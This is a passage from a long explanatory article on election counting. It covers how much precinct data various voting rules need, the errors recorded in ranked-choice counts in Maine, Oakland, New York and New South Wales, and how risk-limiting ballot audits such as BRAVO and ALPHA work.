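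The bit count in the table comes from considering one candidate, *x*, at a time. A ballot matters for *x* only through the set of rivals it ranks below *x*, and there are 2^(*p*−1) such sets. The number of ways to divide *m* ballots among those sets gives the lower bound. The upper bound treats the entries for all *p* candidates as independent, although a voter who ranks *x* above *y* can't also rank *y* above *x*. Chevaleyre and colleagues leave open the factor of *p* between the bounds.

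### Four candidates, ten and twenty

Leaving out the empty set of rivals, an instant runoff has *p*(2^(*p*−1) − 1) entries.

| Numbers to report | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice counts | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Pairwise matrix | 12 | 90 | 380 |
| Instant-runoff entries | 28 | 5,110 | 10,485,740 |
| Possible full rankings | 24 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

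With ten candidates, the instant-runoff table is about 57 times as long as the matrix, but a list of every ranking would be 710 times as long as the table. With twenty candidates, the table would be too long for anyone to post.

By convention, a summable rule's table may grow only as a fixed power of the number of candidates, *p*, and Electowiki grades rules by that power. Plurality, approval and Borda are first-order summable, and most pairwise rules are second-order. Instant-runoff voting has no order because its table grows with 2^*p*, which eventually exceeds every power of *p*.

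"Eventually" can be a long way off. A rule whose table had *p*⁵ entries would count as summable and would need 100,000 numbers for ten candidates, about twenty times as many as an instant runoff. With four candidates the instant runoff's 28 entries fit on one sheet of paper, and this is a real case. Alaska, as FairVote described its rules in March 2026, sends the top four from the primary for congressional and state offices to a ranked-choice general election. A precinct there could post 28 numbers for each race, and anyone could add them up and run the whole count. (Write-in candidates counted separately would add more.)

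The Vermont testimony *Precinct Summability* puts the summary at 40 numbers for four candidates and 1,236 for six. It counts every different ballot a voter could cast, including ballots that rank only some of the candidates, which is more detail than the tally needs. Best-from-subset takes 28 numbers for four candidates and 186 for six. The two methods give the same figure only for two candidates (2 numbers) and three candidates (9 numbers).

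The agreement at three candidates arises because the instant-runoff table then contains the same information as the full set of ballots. *The Failure of Instant Runoff Voting* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) sorts the ballots from Burlington's 2009 mayoral race into nine piles by how they ranked the last three candidates. Montroll had 2,554 first choices at that stage, and 4,064 voters ranked Montroll above Kiss. The difference, 1,510, is the number of ballots that ranked Wright first and Montroll second.

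Limits on the number of choices weaken the convention further. *Ballot length in instant runoff voting* reports that Oakland's ballots have room for three rankings and New York City's for five. If voters can rank up to three candidates, there are 820 different valid ballots with ten candidates and 7,240 with twenty. The number grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so an instant runoff on these ballots technically meets the convention for summability. A five-choice ballot also meets it, but with twenty candidates there are nearly two million possible ballots, too many for a useful summary at a polling place.

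Long tables are also less of a problem for transmission than they seem. A thousand complete rankings of twenty candidates fit in under eight kilobytes, so a precinct with that many ballots would do far better to send them than to send a table of ten million entries. An earlier version of the 2009 paper by Chevaleyre and colleagues raised the objection that storage is too cheap for the size of the summary to matter. Part of the reply was the argument about local checking, which is the better reason for caring about size. A person can watch ballots being counted and copy down 28 totals, but not 5,110.

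All these sizes assume that the precinct reports only once. If the central office replies after each round with the name of the candidate to drop, a precinct with ten candidates sends ten first-choice counts, then nine, and so on down to two, or 54 numbers in all. Allowing replies can also change which of two rules needs less communication. Plurality with runoff needs a longer one-time summary than Borda, but Chevaleyre and colleagues note that it needs less communication than Borda when voters and the center can exchange several messages.

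### When the number of missing ballots is known

The 2009 definition requires a summary that works however many ballots are still to come. Late in a count, officials often know that number. Xia and Conitzer therefore distinguish three versions of compilation complexity, depending on whether officials know only the number of ballots already in hand, only the number still to come, or both.

If no ballots are missing, the summary only needs the winner's name. If a few are missing, it doesn't need the exact size of a lead that is already safe. Suppose Ash has 10 votes, Birch has 3, and four ballots are outstanding in a plurality race. Birch can't catch up, and couldn't even with 5 votes, so the summary can raise Birch's total to 5. Subtracting 5 from both totals then leaves 5 and 0. However many ballots have been counted, no candidate's number in the summary needs to exceed the number of missing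 ballots plus one.

Similar caps work for other rules. Under the Copeland rule, which depends only on who beats whom, each pairwise lead can be capped at one more than the number of missing ballots. Maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best, compares the sizes of pairwise results, so the cap applies to the gaps between them.

The savings are modest. With *p* candidates, *m* ballots counted and *u* missing, Borda needs on the order of *p* log(*up*) bits instead of *p* log(*mp*). When both *m* and *u* are known, the smaller of these sizes is the best possible up to a constant factor. For ten candidates, a million ballots counted and a hundred missing, each total shrinks from 24 bits to 10, but the summary still needs all ten totals. Pairwise rules also still need their whole matrix, with fewer digits in each entry.

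For a single precinct on election night, the missing ballots are those from every other precinct. They usually far outnumber its own, so the cap saves nothing. The cap does help an office that has counted nearly all the ballots. Capped tables are also no longer additive, because once a precinct caps a large local lead, the full lead can't be included in a county total. Xia and Conitzer leave instant-runoff voting to future work.

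### Which tables can belong to a rule

In their 2026 paper, Chevaleyre and colleagues start with a way of summarizing ballots and ask whether it is the smallest adequate summary for any voting rule. They prove that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient for such a rule to exist.

The main one is decomposability. If *P* and *P*′ have the same summary, and so do *Q* and *Q*′, then *P* + *Q* and *P*′ + *Q*′ must have the same summary too. A list of head-to-head winners is not decomposable, as the example of a 3–0 and a 2–1 precinct showed.

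The extra condition rules out summaries that keep a distinction and then lose it too soon. For example, with two candidates, a summary that records the exact vote for up to two ballots but nothing once there are three or more is decomposable. With two ballots, it separates three cases, in which *a* has 0, 1 or 2 votes. Only two winners are possible, so two of these cases must have the same winner. Once another ballot is added, the summary is identical for those two cases, whatever ballots follow. Their winners can therefore never differ, so the two cases are equivalent and the smallest summary would merge them.

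Two classes are problematic if they are different now but merge whichever single ballot is added. The rule can distinguish such classes only by their current winners, so with *p* candidates, at most *p* classes can all be problematic with one another. The proof that this condition is sufficient builds a suitable rule step by step, assigning winners to classes and finding extra ballots that will separate any two classes with the same winner. The paper describes the cases where this condition matters as extremely weird. For every reasonable summary, it is enough to check decomposability and that any two different classes stay different after some single ballot is added.

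One table that passes the test records how often each candidate appears in each position. It is exactly what a precinct needs for a familiar rule, plurality with ties broken by second places, then third places, and so on. The Bucklin rule needs only the upper part of the table, because it depends on the smallest number of top places within which some candidate appears on a majority of ballots. With *p* candidates, that number is never more than *p*/2 + 1, so in a ten-candidate election positions seven to ten never matter.

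The smallest sufficient summary is still unknown for two old pairwise rules. Young's rule is based on the fewest voters who would have to be removed to make a candidate the Condorcet winner, and Dodgson's on the fewest swaps of neighboring candidates on the ballots that would do the same. A sufficient table is known for each, with entries for sets of candidates as in an instant runoff. The paper conjectures that neither table can be smaller, but reports that considerable time spent trying to prove or disprove this was unsuccessful.

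### Electing several winners

With several seats, the summary may have to describe whole committees. *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate for Multi-Winner Voting Rules* (Karia and Lang, 2024) extends the theory to rules that fill *k* seats. The size of the summary depends mainly on whether the rule scores candidates one at a time. For twenty candidates and five seats, the paper's results give the following.

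| Rule | What the precinct reports | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote: the five with the most first choices | First-choice counts | 20 |
| Borda for several seats: the five highest totals | Points totals | 20 |
| Rules that elect a committee whose members each beat or tie every outsider, if there is one | Pairwise matrix | 380 |
| Proportional approval voting | A score for every committee | 15,504 |
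| Sequential plurality: elect the first-choice leader, delete that name from all ballots, repeat | A count for every ordered top five | 1,860,480 |

Proportional approval voting is designed to give sizable minorities a share of the seats. Each ballot gives a committee one point for the first member the voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins. Separate totals for candidates aren't enough to find the winner, because the points a member adds depend on who else is on the committee, but each committee's score can be summed across precincts.

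It is unclear how many bits these scores need, because committees that share members have related scores and nobody has counted which combinations of scores are possible. For proportional approval voting, Karia and Lang's lower bound uses only committees with no members in common, and twenty candidates can form only four of these at once. Their upper bound treats all 15,504 scores as independent. The number of bits needed could lie anywhere between the two bounds, so it would be premature to call the rule's summary inherently huge.

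Electowiki separates two standards for multi-winner elections. Under weak summability, the number of seats is fixed, and the table may grow quickly as seats are added. Strong summability requires one short table that works for any number of seats. Proportional approval voting meets the weak standard. Karia and Lang could not determine which ballot groups are equivalent under the single transferable vote, the most widely used proportional rule on ranked ballots. The single-winner result doesn't carry over directly, because the single transferable vote also transfers surplus votes. Karia and Lang also left open two proportional rules for approval ballots, Phragmén's and the Method of Equal Shares.

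### Small tables and fast counts

Compilation complexity measures only the length of the summary, not the time needed to work out the winner from it. One rule can need a shorter summary than another but take longer to produce a winner.

Kemeny's rule scores every possible order of the candidates. For each pair, it counts the voters who rank the two the same way as the order does, then adds up these counts. It elects the candidate at the top of the highest-scoring order. For Ash, Birch and Cedar, the order Birch-Cedar-Ash scores 7 + 6 + 6 = 19, more than any other. The rule uses only the pairwise matrix and always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the matrix is its smallest summary and precincts can post it. But finding the best order is NP-hard, so no method can do it in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of candidates unless P = NP, which most computer scientists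 think is false.

An instant runoff, by contrast, is easy to compute once all the ballots are in one file. A program needs at most *p* − 1 passes through the file, one per round, which takes a moment even for millions of ballots. But no computer can run the count from the precinct tapes alone.

NP-hardness, like summability, describes growth, so it too can mislead about small elections. With ten candidates, a laptop can quickly score all 3,628,800 orders for Kemeny's rule. With twenty, it can still find the best order quickly by building it up set by set, working through 1,048,576 sets of candidates. The hardness of Kemeny's rule would therefore not stop anyone from checking the winner of an ordinary public election against the posted matrices.

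## Instant-runoff counts in one place and the errors on record

Officials usually can't determine the winner of an instant runoff with four or more candidates from precinct tapes, so they have to bring the full rankings together before counting past the first round. Maine has done this for statewide contests since 2018, transporting the rankings mostly by road.

### Maine's count in June 2026

Five contests in Maine's primary on June 9, 2026 had no majority winner on first choices, including three large ones: the Republican and Democratic nominations for governor and the Democratic nomination for the 2nd Congressional District. The Maine Monitor's *Maine has never seen a ranked-choice primary like this one* describes how the rankings reached Augusta, the state capital. Towns with ballot scanners save the rankings on encrypted memory sticks. Small towns that count by hand send their paper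 ballots, which state staff scan. Police drive both to Augusta because the scanners have no internet connection. Roughly 330 of the state's 487 municipalities use scanners, according to The Maine Wire (2026), whose coverage is critical of ranked-choice voting.

Staff worked in a conference room that was open to the public and streamed on YouTube. They loaded each town's data and checked it against the figures the town had reported. The program that runs the rounds takes minutes, but it could not start until these checks were done. Secretary of State Shenna Bellows would normally have presided, but she was running for governor and left the count to two deputies.

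One of them, Julie Flynn, said that people often ask why each town can't run its own ranked-choice count and add the results together, and answered that the software needs all the ballots in one place. This is right about separate runoffs, because two towns might eliminate different candidates. But towns could in principle post the full instant-runoff table, with a count for each candidate against each set of rivals, and those tables can be added together. The elimination orders in PenBay Pilot's *Maine Secretary of State’s Office determines ranked choice tabulations* (2026) show four candidates in the congressional race, five in the Democratic race for governor and eight in the Republican one. Leaving aside write-ins, each town would have had to post 28 numbers for the congressional race, 75 for the Democratic race and 1,016 for the Republican race.

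Anyone who added up only the first choices would have picked the wrong winner in two of the three large races. Nirav Shah led the first round of the Democratic race for governor, but Hannah Pingree overtook him in later rounds, and Matt Dunlap likewise overtook Joe Baldacci in the congressional race.

Staff began the count on June 12, hoped to finish on June 17, and announced the winners at about 1:40 a.m. on June 19, ten days after the vote. The Maine Monitor's *Inside the 17-hour final day of Maine’s ranked-choice voting count* lists what held them up. Some towns had sent the wrong memory stick or none at all, and some sticks wouldn't load. South Berwick's paperwork didn't match its results, so police went back for the ballots. On the last day, results from several towns appeared incorrectly in the spreadsheet, and staff had to reload them.

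One congressional candidate's name had a period after the middle initial in most columns of the spreadsheet but not all, and the program treated the two spellings as two people. That would have split the candidate's votes between two names, and the program could have eliminated either one. Staff corrected the spelling before running the rounds.

Maine had similar problems in 2022, when a detective had to collect ballots from the town of Palermo because the state was missing seven that a scanner had rejected, and memory sticks from three other places were in the wrong format (Bangor Daily News, 2022). The 2026 count finished about a day behind the 2018 primary's pace and hours ahead of the 2024 general election's (Bangor Daily News, 2026). Bobby Charles, who won the Republican nomination for governor, complained of too many "failure points" in collecting the data and promised to push for repeal.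 The League of Women Voters of Maine defended the timeline but wanted preliminary results at the end of each day, as Portland, Oregon, published in 2024. Publishing preliminary rounds would address much of the complaint about waiting, but the memory sticks would take just as long to reach Augusta.

A less noticed weakness is that Maine's law allows only candidates who were among the top three at the end of the next-to-last round to request a recount. In a field of eight, a candidate eliminated early because of a data error would have no right to one.

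### Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., held its first ranked-choice primary on June 16, 2026, a week after Maine's. Voters could rank up to five candidates. Ballots did not have to travel far within the city, and the wait for results came mainly from mail ballots. The DC Board of Elections (2026) released first choices on election night, accepted ballots postmarked by Election Day until June 26, and planned to certify the results on July 17. The day after the vote, the board's chair told WTOP (*Chair of DC elections gives update on tabulating ranked choice votes*) that workers still had over 20,000 mail ballots to process, most of them dropped off at vote centers.

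PBS expected the later rounds by June 21, five days before the deadline for mail ballots, so a tally at that stage would be provisional. The mayoral primary needed no later rounds because Janeese Lewis George won a majority of first choices. IVN, an outlet sympathetic to voting reform, reported that the citywide at-large council race and the Ward 1 council race did need them. When a candidate has a majority of first choices, precinct totals are enough to identify the winner even under instant-runoff voting, so the central count matters only in races where no candidate has one.

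### A blank first choice in Oakland

Some voters leave the first column of a ranked ballot blank and mark someone in the second. ABC News reported that in Maine's 2nd Congressional District in 2024, more than 12,000 ballots had no first choice, and staff had to check them for second choices. The counting rule has to specify how to treat such a ballot, and the software has to follow it.

Suppose 21 voters cast these ballots for Ash, Birch and Cedar.

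| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ash | blank |
| 6 | Birch | Cedar |
| 5 | Cedar | Ash |
| 2 | blank | Cedar |

The program can skip the blank and count the last two ballots for Cedar from the first round, or it can suspend those ballots for that round because their first column is empty.

| Stage | Move past the blank | Suspend the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Ash 8, Birch 6, Cedar 7 | Ash 8, Birch 6, Cedar 5 |
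| Eliminated | Birch | Cedar |
| Final round | Cedar 13, Ash 8 | Ash 13, Birch 6 |

An error affecting two ballots changes which candidate is eliminated first, and therefore who wins. Correcting it turns a seven-vote win for Ash into a five-vote win for Cedar. The final margins don't show that the outcome depends on so few ballots.

This happened in the November 2022 election for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board, with Nick Resnick in Ash's position, Pecolia Manigo in Birch's and Mike Hutchinson in Cedar's. Under the rules in Alameda County, which runs Oakland's elections, the next choice moves up when a ranking is blank. But the county had set its system to suspend such ballots, which affected 235 of them by its own account. Hutchinson came third and was eliminated first. Under the correct setting, Manigo would have been eliminated first, and according to a post on Election Law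 Blog, Manigo's supporters strongly preferred Hutchinson to Resnick as their second choice.

The county certified Resnick's victory on December 8. FairVote and the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, which both support instant-runoff voting, then found the error by running the county's cast vote records through separate software. Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* quotes Sean Dugar of the coalition as saying it was "simply a button that was left checked". The registrar confirmed the mistake less than a week after hearing of it and announced it on December 28, fifty days after the election. The announcement did not name the new winner, and Oakland North's *‘Guess what I just found out — I won the election’* (2023) reported that voters learned who had won from Hutchinson's Facebook page.

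The error took longer to correct than to find. Hutchinson went to court on December 29, the day after the announcement, to overturn the certification. Resnick's lawyer argued that the registrar had no legal power to retabulate a certified election, and Resnick took office on January 9, 2023. The registrar's mistake led to two lawsuits, and a judge ordered officials to unseal and recount the ballots, according to the Alameda Post. Resnick stepped down on February 21. On March 6, almost four months after the vote, a court declared Hutchinson the winner, according to Ballotpedia's *Mike Hutchinson (California)*.

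The same setting had applied to every ranked-choice contest in the county, and the registrar found that it changed no other outcome. The setting can be correct under another jurisdiction's rules. The official ballot from the DC Board of Elections (2026) warns voters that skipping more than one ranking may make their vote inactive. A ballot with two blanks and then Cedar therefore counts for Cedar in Oakland but may count for nobody in Washington.

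### Test ballots in New York and a software bug in New South Wales

New York City first used ranked-choice voting for a mayoral primary in June 2021. A week after the vote, the city's Board of Elections published preliminary round-by-round results, and Eric Adams's campaign pointed out that the total was over 100,000 votes higher than on election night. Staff had left about 135,000 test ballots in the file, and the program correctly counted the file it was given. The board withdrew the figures the same day and published corrected ones the next. Adams led in both versions and won the final count.

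The 2012 council elections in New South Wales, Australia, are a harder case because the fault was in the counting software. These were multi-seat contests under the single transferable vote, and the state's version chose at random which surplus ballots to pass on, so the same ballots could elect different people on different runs. Around four years later, Andrew Conway, Vanessa Teague and two colleagues recounted the published ballot data with their own program and found a bug that had affected the town of Griffith, where Rina Mercuri narrowly missed a seat. The team estimated that Mercuri should have had a 91% chance of winning and that the bug had cut this to about 10%. The electoral commission fixed its code, but the council had already served its term.

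### Ballots missing from ordinary counts

Published results sometimes omit ballots in elections where voters mark one name, too. After the November 3, 2026 midterms, Latah County, Idaho, found that its reported results had left out 2,342 early ballots, or 13% of the 18,104 cast. The scanners had counted them, and Mitchell (2026), in *Latah County recount found insignificant*, reports that the missing votes turned up on a memory stick. A full recount on November 10 and 11 changed no winner. Officials in Bannock County, also in Idaho, did not run 333 ballots from one precinct through a scanner on election night, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Idaho election officials find 2,675 ballots left out of results*. A year earlier, Elmore County had missed 373 of 3,193 ballots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Results of Elmore County hand recount doesn’t change election outcome* (2025).

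Idaho also audited Latah County that month. Auditors counted over 2,400 ballots by hand and found that the machines had read them correctly. The county's error happened after the machines had finished, so the hand count had no bearing on it. According to Pullman Radio's *Idaho Secretary of State Recommends Changes to Latah County Election Night Reporting* (2026), the state advised appointing an observer to make sure that all results get uploaded.

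In Seminole County, Georgia, an omission of this kind reversed the apparent result of a state House race. About 388 more voters had checked in on Election Day than the reported totals accounted for. Once the county added the missing results, Gerald Greene went from 58 votes behind to 262 ahead. The state blamed a memory card that nobody had uploaded. Trapnell (2026), in *Georgia election upended by memory stick votes faces imminent deadline*, reports that the county's elections supervisor denied this and said the system had failed to finish processing the last precinct.

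### Does central counting cause the errors?

Opponents of ranked-choice voting cite Oakland as proof that the method fails in practice. *Alameda County is the Unofficial Poster Child of Ranked-Choice Voting’s Failures*, published by the advocacy group FGA, lists it with contests where the winner was supposedly not the most popular candidate. FairVote called Oakland a fixable human error of a kind that also occurs in single-choice elections.

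| Case | Fault | Who noticed | When | Effect on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland 2022, ranked | Wrong setting | Outside analysts | Within 50 days | Wrong person took office |
| New York 2021, ranked | Test ballots in the file | A campaign | Day of release | None |
| Griffith 2012, ranked | Software bug | Researchers | About four years later | Probably cost one candidate a seat |
| Maine 2026, ranked | One name spelled two ways | State staff | Before the rounds ran | None |
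| Latah County 2026, single choice | Counted votes not transferred | County officials | Within six days | None |
| Bannock County 2026, single choice | Ballots not scanned | Officials | Within a week | None |
| Seminole County 2026, single choice | Results not fully loaded | State officials | Within four days | Apparent leader changed before certification |

Central counting did not cause the Oakland error. If every precinct had run its own machine with the same setting, the machines would have suspended the same ballots. Posting local tables might not have exposed the error. In the 21-ballot example, a pairwise matrix shows Cedar beating Ash by 13 to 8, but this doesn't prove a mistake, because an instant runoff can correctly eliminate a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head.

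Centralized counting is vulnerable to problems in transport, though single-choice counts also move data on memory sticks and sometimes lose it. In Seminole County, officials could simply add the missing votes to the totals. In an instant runoff, votes from a late stick can change the order of elimination, so officials must rerun the count, and one lost stick can delay the count for a whole state. Outsiders also can't check the result against precinct tapes, as they can in a plurality race. The Idaho cases are weak evidence for the value of that check, however, because officials found those errors themselves.

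FGA's remaining complaint, about winners who trailed on first choices, concerns the instant-runoff rule rather than counting errors. Pingree and Dunlap won that way in Maine, and the count worked as intended. But the rule can make errors more likely, because it needs instructions for cases that don't arise when voters mark one name, such as a blank followed by a choice, and somebody can get each of those settings wrong. It can also magnify a small mistake. Leaving out two ballots changes the margin of a two-candidate plurality race by at most two votes, but in the example it reversed a five-vote win. FairVote is right that people make configuration errors in all kinds of elections, but this one could only happen with a ranked ballot.

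These cases show that errors can happen under either kind of rule, but they can't establish how often. Which errors are on record also depends on who looked for them. Outsiders found the Oakland and Griffith errors because they had ballot data and their own software, and similar errors elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. Far more places use single-choice ballots, so a longer list of their mistakes wouldn't show a higher error rate. A clean record over a small number of races doesn't rule out a substantial error rate either. By FairVote's count, which The Maine Monitor cites, Maine had held 24 ranked-choice races with at least three candidates before the June results. Even if all 24 elected the right person, a run like that would happen about one time in twenty if each race had an independent 12% chance of a wrong winner.

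### What each remedy catches

RCTab, a free, open-source program from the Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center, reads cast vote records from several manufacturers' systems and runs the rounds under rules that the user sets. Repeating the count with a second program such as RCTab can expose a bug like the one in Griffith. It can also expose a wrong setting if someone configures the second program from the election law. If staff copy the wrong setting from the first system, both programs will report the same wrong winner. A second program also doesn't help when the file of cast vote records is wrong, as in New York, or incomplete, as in Latah County.

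When outsiders do the second count from published cast vote records, they need the records before certification to catch errors in time. Alameda County used to release its records only on request and after certification, according to the Alameda Post's *County Supervisors Tighten Election Procedures*. If FairVote had been able to run the Oakland records in November, the county could have fixed the setting before certifying anyone, without a resignation or a court order. The county has since adopted a new policy on releasing the records. Alameda County's *Ranked Choice Voting Results* (2023) states that its first-round totals include lower choices moved up from skipped rankings, so readers can see which treatment the county used.

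A test election would have taken even less work. Staff feed in a small set of made-up ballots, including some marked irregularly, and compare the program's winner with one they have worked out by hand. The 21 ballots above would work, since a system that elects Ash has the wrong setting for Oakland. Test ballots that were all filled in from the first column would not have revealed the error. Staff also have to remove the test ballots afterward, which New York's board failed to do.

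The simplest safeguard is the canvass's comparison of ballots with voter check-ins. It exposed the missing votes in Seminole County and would have caught New York's extra ballots before publication. It would not have caught Oakland's error, because the 235 suspended ballots were in the file all along. Like the other checks here, it also relies on the scanner's reading of each ballot, which only a recount or audit of the paper ballots can test.

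## What a risk-limiting audit guarantees

A risk-limiting audit tests a reported winner against a random sample of the paper ballots. Auditors begin by assuming the reported outcome is wrong, meaning that an accurate hand count of all the ballots would show a different winner. They then read randomly chosen ballots until the sample gives strong evidence against that assumption. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

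In *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, Stark (2008) chose "the outcome is wrong" as the null hypothesis, or starting assumption, because confirming a loser as the winner is a worse mistake than doing some unnecessary counting. If auditors assumed that the outcome was right, it could pass just because a tiny sample contained no sign of trouble. Under Stark's approach, a sample can confirm an outcome, but only a full hand count can overturn one, so the audit can't unseat the rightful winner if the paper record is sound and people count it accurately.

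### From flat percentages to a test of the outcome

Since 1965, California has required a hand count in a random 1% of each county's precincts. A fixed-percentage audit like this can expose a badly broken machine, but it doesn't reliably detect a wrong winner. Suppose altered votes in ten of a county's 100 precincts have changed the outcome of a local race. A 1% sample is one precinct, and there is a 90% chance that it has no altered votes. Stark pointed out that no flat percentage short of 100% gives high confidence in every contest, because the error needed to change the winner depends on the margin.

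Earlier researchers asked how many precincts auditors must check to have a good chance of finding at least one error if the outcome is wrong. But hand counts routinely turn up small errors, and these methods included no rule for what to do after finding one. *Auditing Elections*, a set of university course notes, describes the later change in approach as a move from detection to evidence.

Stark's first method sampled whole precincts in stages, adding more until the errors found were too small to be plausible if the outcome was wrong. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) reports on pilots in four elections in three counties during 2008. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) presents a simpler method that samples individual ballots and needs only the reported result from the voting system.

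### What a 5% risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner lost, there is at least a 95% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count and correct the result.

The chance that a winner who passes the audit is the wrong one also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong, so it need not be 5%. Suppose officials audit 1,000 contests, every correct outcome passes, and wrong outcomes pass as often as the limit allows.

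| Wrong outcomes among the 1,000 | Wrong outcomes that pass, on average | Share of passing outcomes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 500 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100% |

Auditors can calculate the chance that a particular winner is wrong only if they assign probabilities to the possible true tallies before sampling. Bayesian audits do this, and Morin, McClearn and colleagues describe a version that is also risk-limiting. An ordinary risk limit doesn't require these probabilities, because it holds whatever the true tally is.

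A low risk limit doesn't make an audit informative. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, note that always demanding a full hand count is a risk-limiting procedure with no risk. Officials could also meet a 5% limit by rolling a twenty-sided die and counting every ballot unless it landed on one, but then a roll of one would end the audit without anyone learning anything about the votes. A useful audit must also be able to finish early, based on the ballots examined, when the reported winner actually won.

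### A race reported at 55 to 45

Suppose the reported result is 55% for Ash and 45% for Birch, and the risk limit is 5%. Auditors draw a ballot at random, read it and put it back. They keep a running score that starts at 1. A vote for Ash multiplies the score by 1.1, a vote for Birch multiplies it by 0.9, and any other ballot leaves it unchanged. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, they stop and confirm Ash. They can switch to a full hand count at any point before that.

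Each multiplier is the probability of a vote under the reported result divided by its probability under a tie. For Ash, that is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. For Birch, it is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The score is therefore the number of times as likely the sequence of ballots is under the reported shares as under a tie. BRAVO applies the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to ballots.

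| Votes for Ash and Birch in a sample of 600 | Score |
|---|---|
| 330–270 | 20.2 |
| 320–280 | 2.7 |
| 315–285 | 1.0 |
| 300–300 | 0.05 |

The fastest possible audit would take 32 ballots, all for Ash.

### Why a wrong outcome rarely reaches 20

An exact tie is the hardest case to tell apart from a win for Ash. In a tie, each vote drawn is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so the score stays the same on average. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a tenth of their current money on Ash at every draw, at fair odds.

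If 1,000 gamblers did this separately, each quitting on reaching $20, their expected total would stay at $1,000 because the bets are fair. If more than 50 of them were expected to reach $20, those winners alone would have an expected total above $1,000. The others couldn't offset this, because nobody's money can fall below zero. Each gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in twenty. This result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

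If Birch really won, the bets are worse than fair, so the chance of reaching 20 is even smaller. For example, if Ash's true share is 48%, the average multiplier is 0.48 × 1.1 + 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.996.

The inequality covers the whole sequence of draws, so auditors can check the score after every ballot without raising the risk. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate score for the winner against each loser, and all the scores must reach 20. If the outcome is wrong, at least one loser actually tied or beat the reported winner, and the score for that pair has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

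### Why about 600 ballots are enough

If the reported shares are accurate, each vote raises the natural logarithm of the score by an average of

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the score takes around 600 votes to reach 20. A standard formula that allows for the score overshooting 20 gives 608 votes.

This calculation doesn't use the size of the electorate, so auditors should expect to read about 600 ballots both in a city that cast 50,000 and in a state that cast 5 million. A flat 1% sample would be only 50 ballots in a town that cast 5,000, 500 in the city, and 50,000 in the state, which is far more than the state needs.

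The number of ballots an audit needs varies widely by chance. Zagórski and colleagues calculated that audits of the same 55–45 race with a 10% risk limit need about 470 ballots on average, with half finishing within 332 and one in ten needing 974 or more. The margin affects the number even more, because halving it roughly quadruples the expected sample. With a one-point margin and a 10% limit, auditors should expect to read about 46,000 ballots.

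Most statewide races are not that close. Lindeman and colleagues looked at 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 and found that the median expected audit sample was 307 ballots per state.

### When the winner is right but the shares are wrong

BRAVO works poorly if Ash won by less than reported. The score tends to shrink when Ash's true share is below about 52.5%, so if Ash won with 52%, the audit will probably end in a full hand count even though the reported outcome was right.

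The fix from Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, is to let auditors revise their estimate of the winner's share as they go. The score after ballot *j* is

*T*ⱼ = *T*ⱼ₋₁ × [ (*X*ⱼ/*μ*ⱼ) × (*η*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)/(*u* − *μ*ⱼ) + (*u* − *η*ⱼ)/(*u* − *μ*ⱼ) ].

- *X*ⱼ is the value of the ballot: 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser and ½ for anything else.
- *u* is the largest value a ballot can have, which is 1 here.
- *μ*ⱼ is the average value the next draw would have if the race were tied.
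- *η*ⱼ is the auditors' current estimate of the true average.

When *μ*ⱼ is 0.5 and *η*ⱼ is fixed at 0.55, the multipliers are again 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The estimate *η*ⱼ can depend on every ballot drawn so far but not on the next one, so in a tie the bet is still fair and Ville's inequality still applies.

Auditors also no longer have to put each ballot back before drawing the next. Suppose there are 1,000 ballots, each for Ash or Birch, and the first 600 drawn include 330 for Ash. If the race were tied, only 170 of the other 400 would be for Ash, so *μ*ⱼ falls to 0.425 and another Ash vote counts as stronger evidence. Since *X*ⱼ can take any value from 0 to *u*, the same formula works for other sampling designs and for many other counting rules, including ranked ones. In some of Stark's examples where the winner was right but the reported shares were wrong, ALPHA needed samples five orders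 of magnitude smaller than BRAVO's.

### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematics assumes that the paper auditors sample from includes every valid ballot and no others, and that it stays intact until the audit ends. If someone swaps ballots in storage, the sample will reflect the replacements. The compliance audit is meant to guard against this. Besides the sheet counts and seal checks already described, *Auditing Elections* recommends photographing each seal, reviewing video of the storage room and checking the logs to confirm that at least two people accompanied the ballots whenever they were outside secure storage.

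Auditors also need a ballot manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. If Box 1 holds 250 ballots and Box 2 holds 300, the random number 260 means the tenth ballot in Box 2. A ballot missing from the manifest can never be in the sample. Suppose the manifest covers 80,000 ballots that favor Ash by 44,000 to 36,000 but omits 20,000 that favor Birch by 18,000 to 2,000. Birch won by 8,000 votes, but the audit samples only the listed ballots, which favor Ash 55–45, and will almost certainly confirm Ash as the winner. The compliance audit's count of sheets should reveal the missing ballots, but making a manifest without relying on the voting system can be difficult, according to Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020).

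A manifest can also list ballots that don't exist. Auditors can protect the risk limit by treating any ballot they can't find as the worst possible one for the reported winner. The software in *You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) includes a version of this remedy under the name "manifest phantoms to evil zombies".

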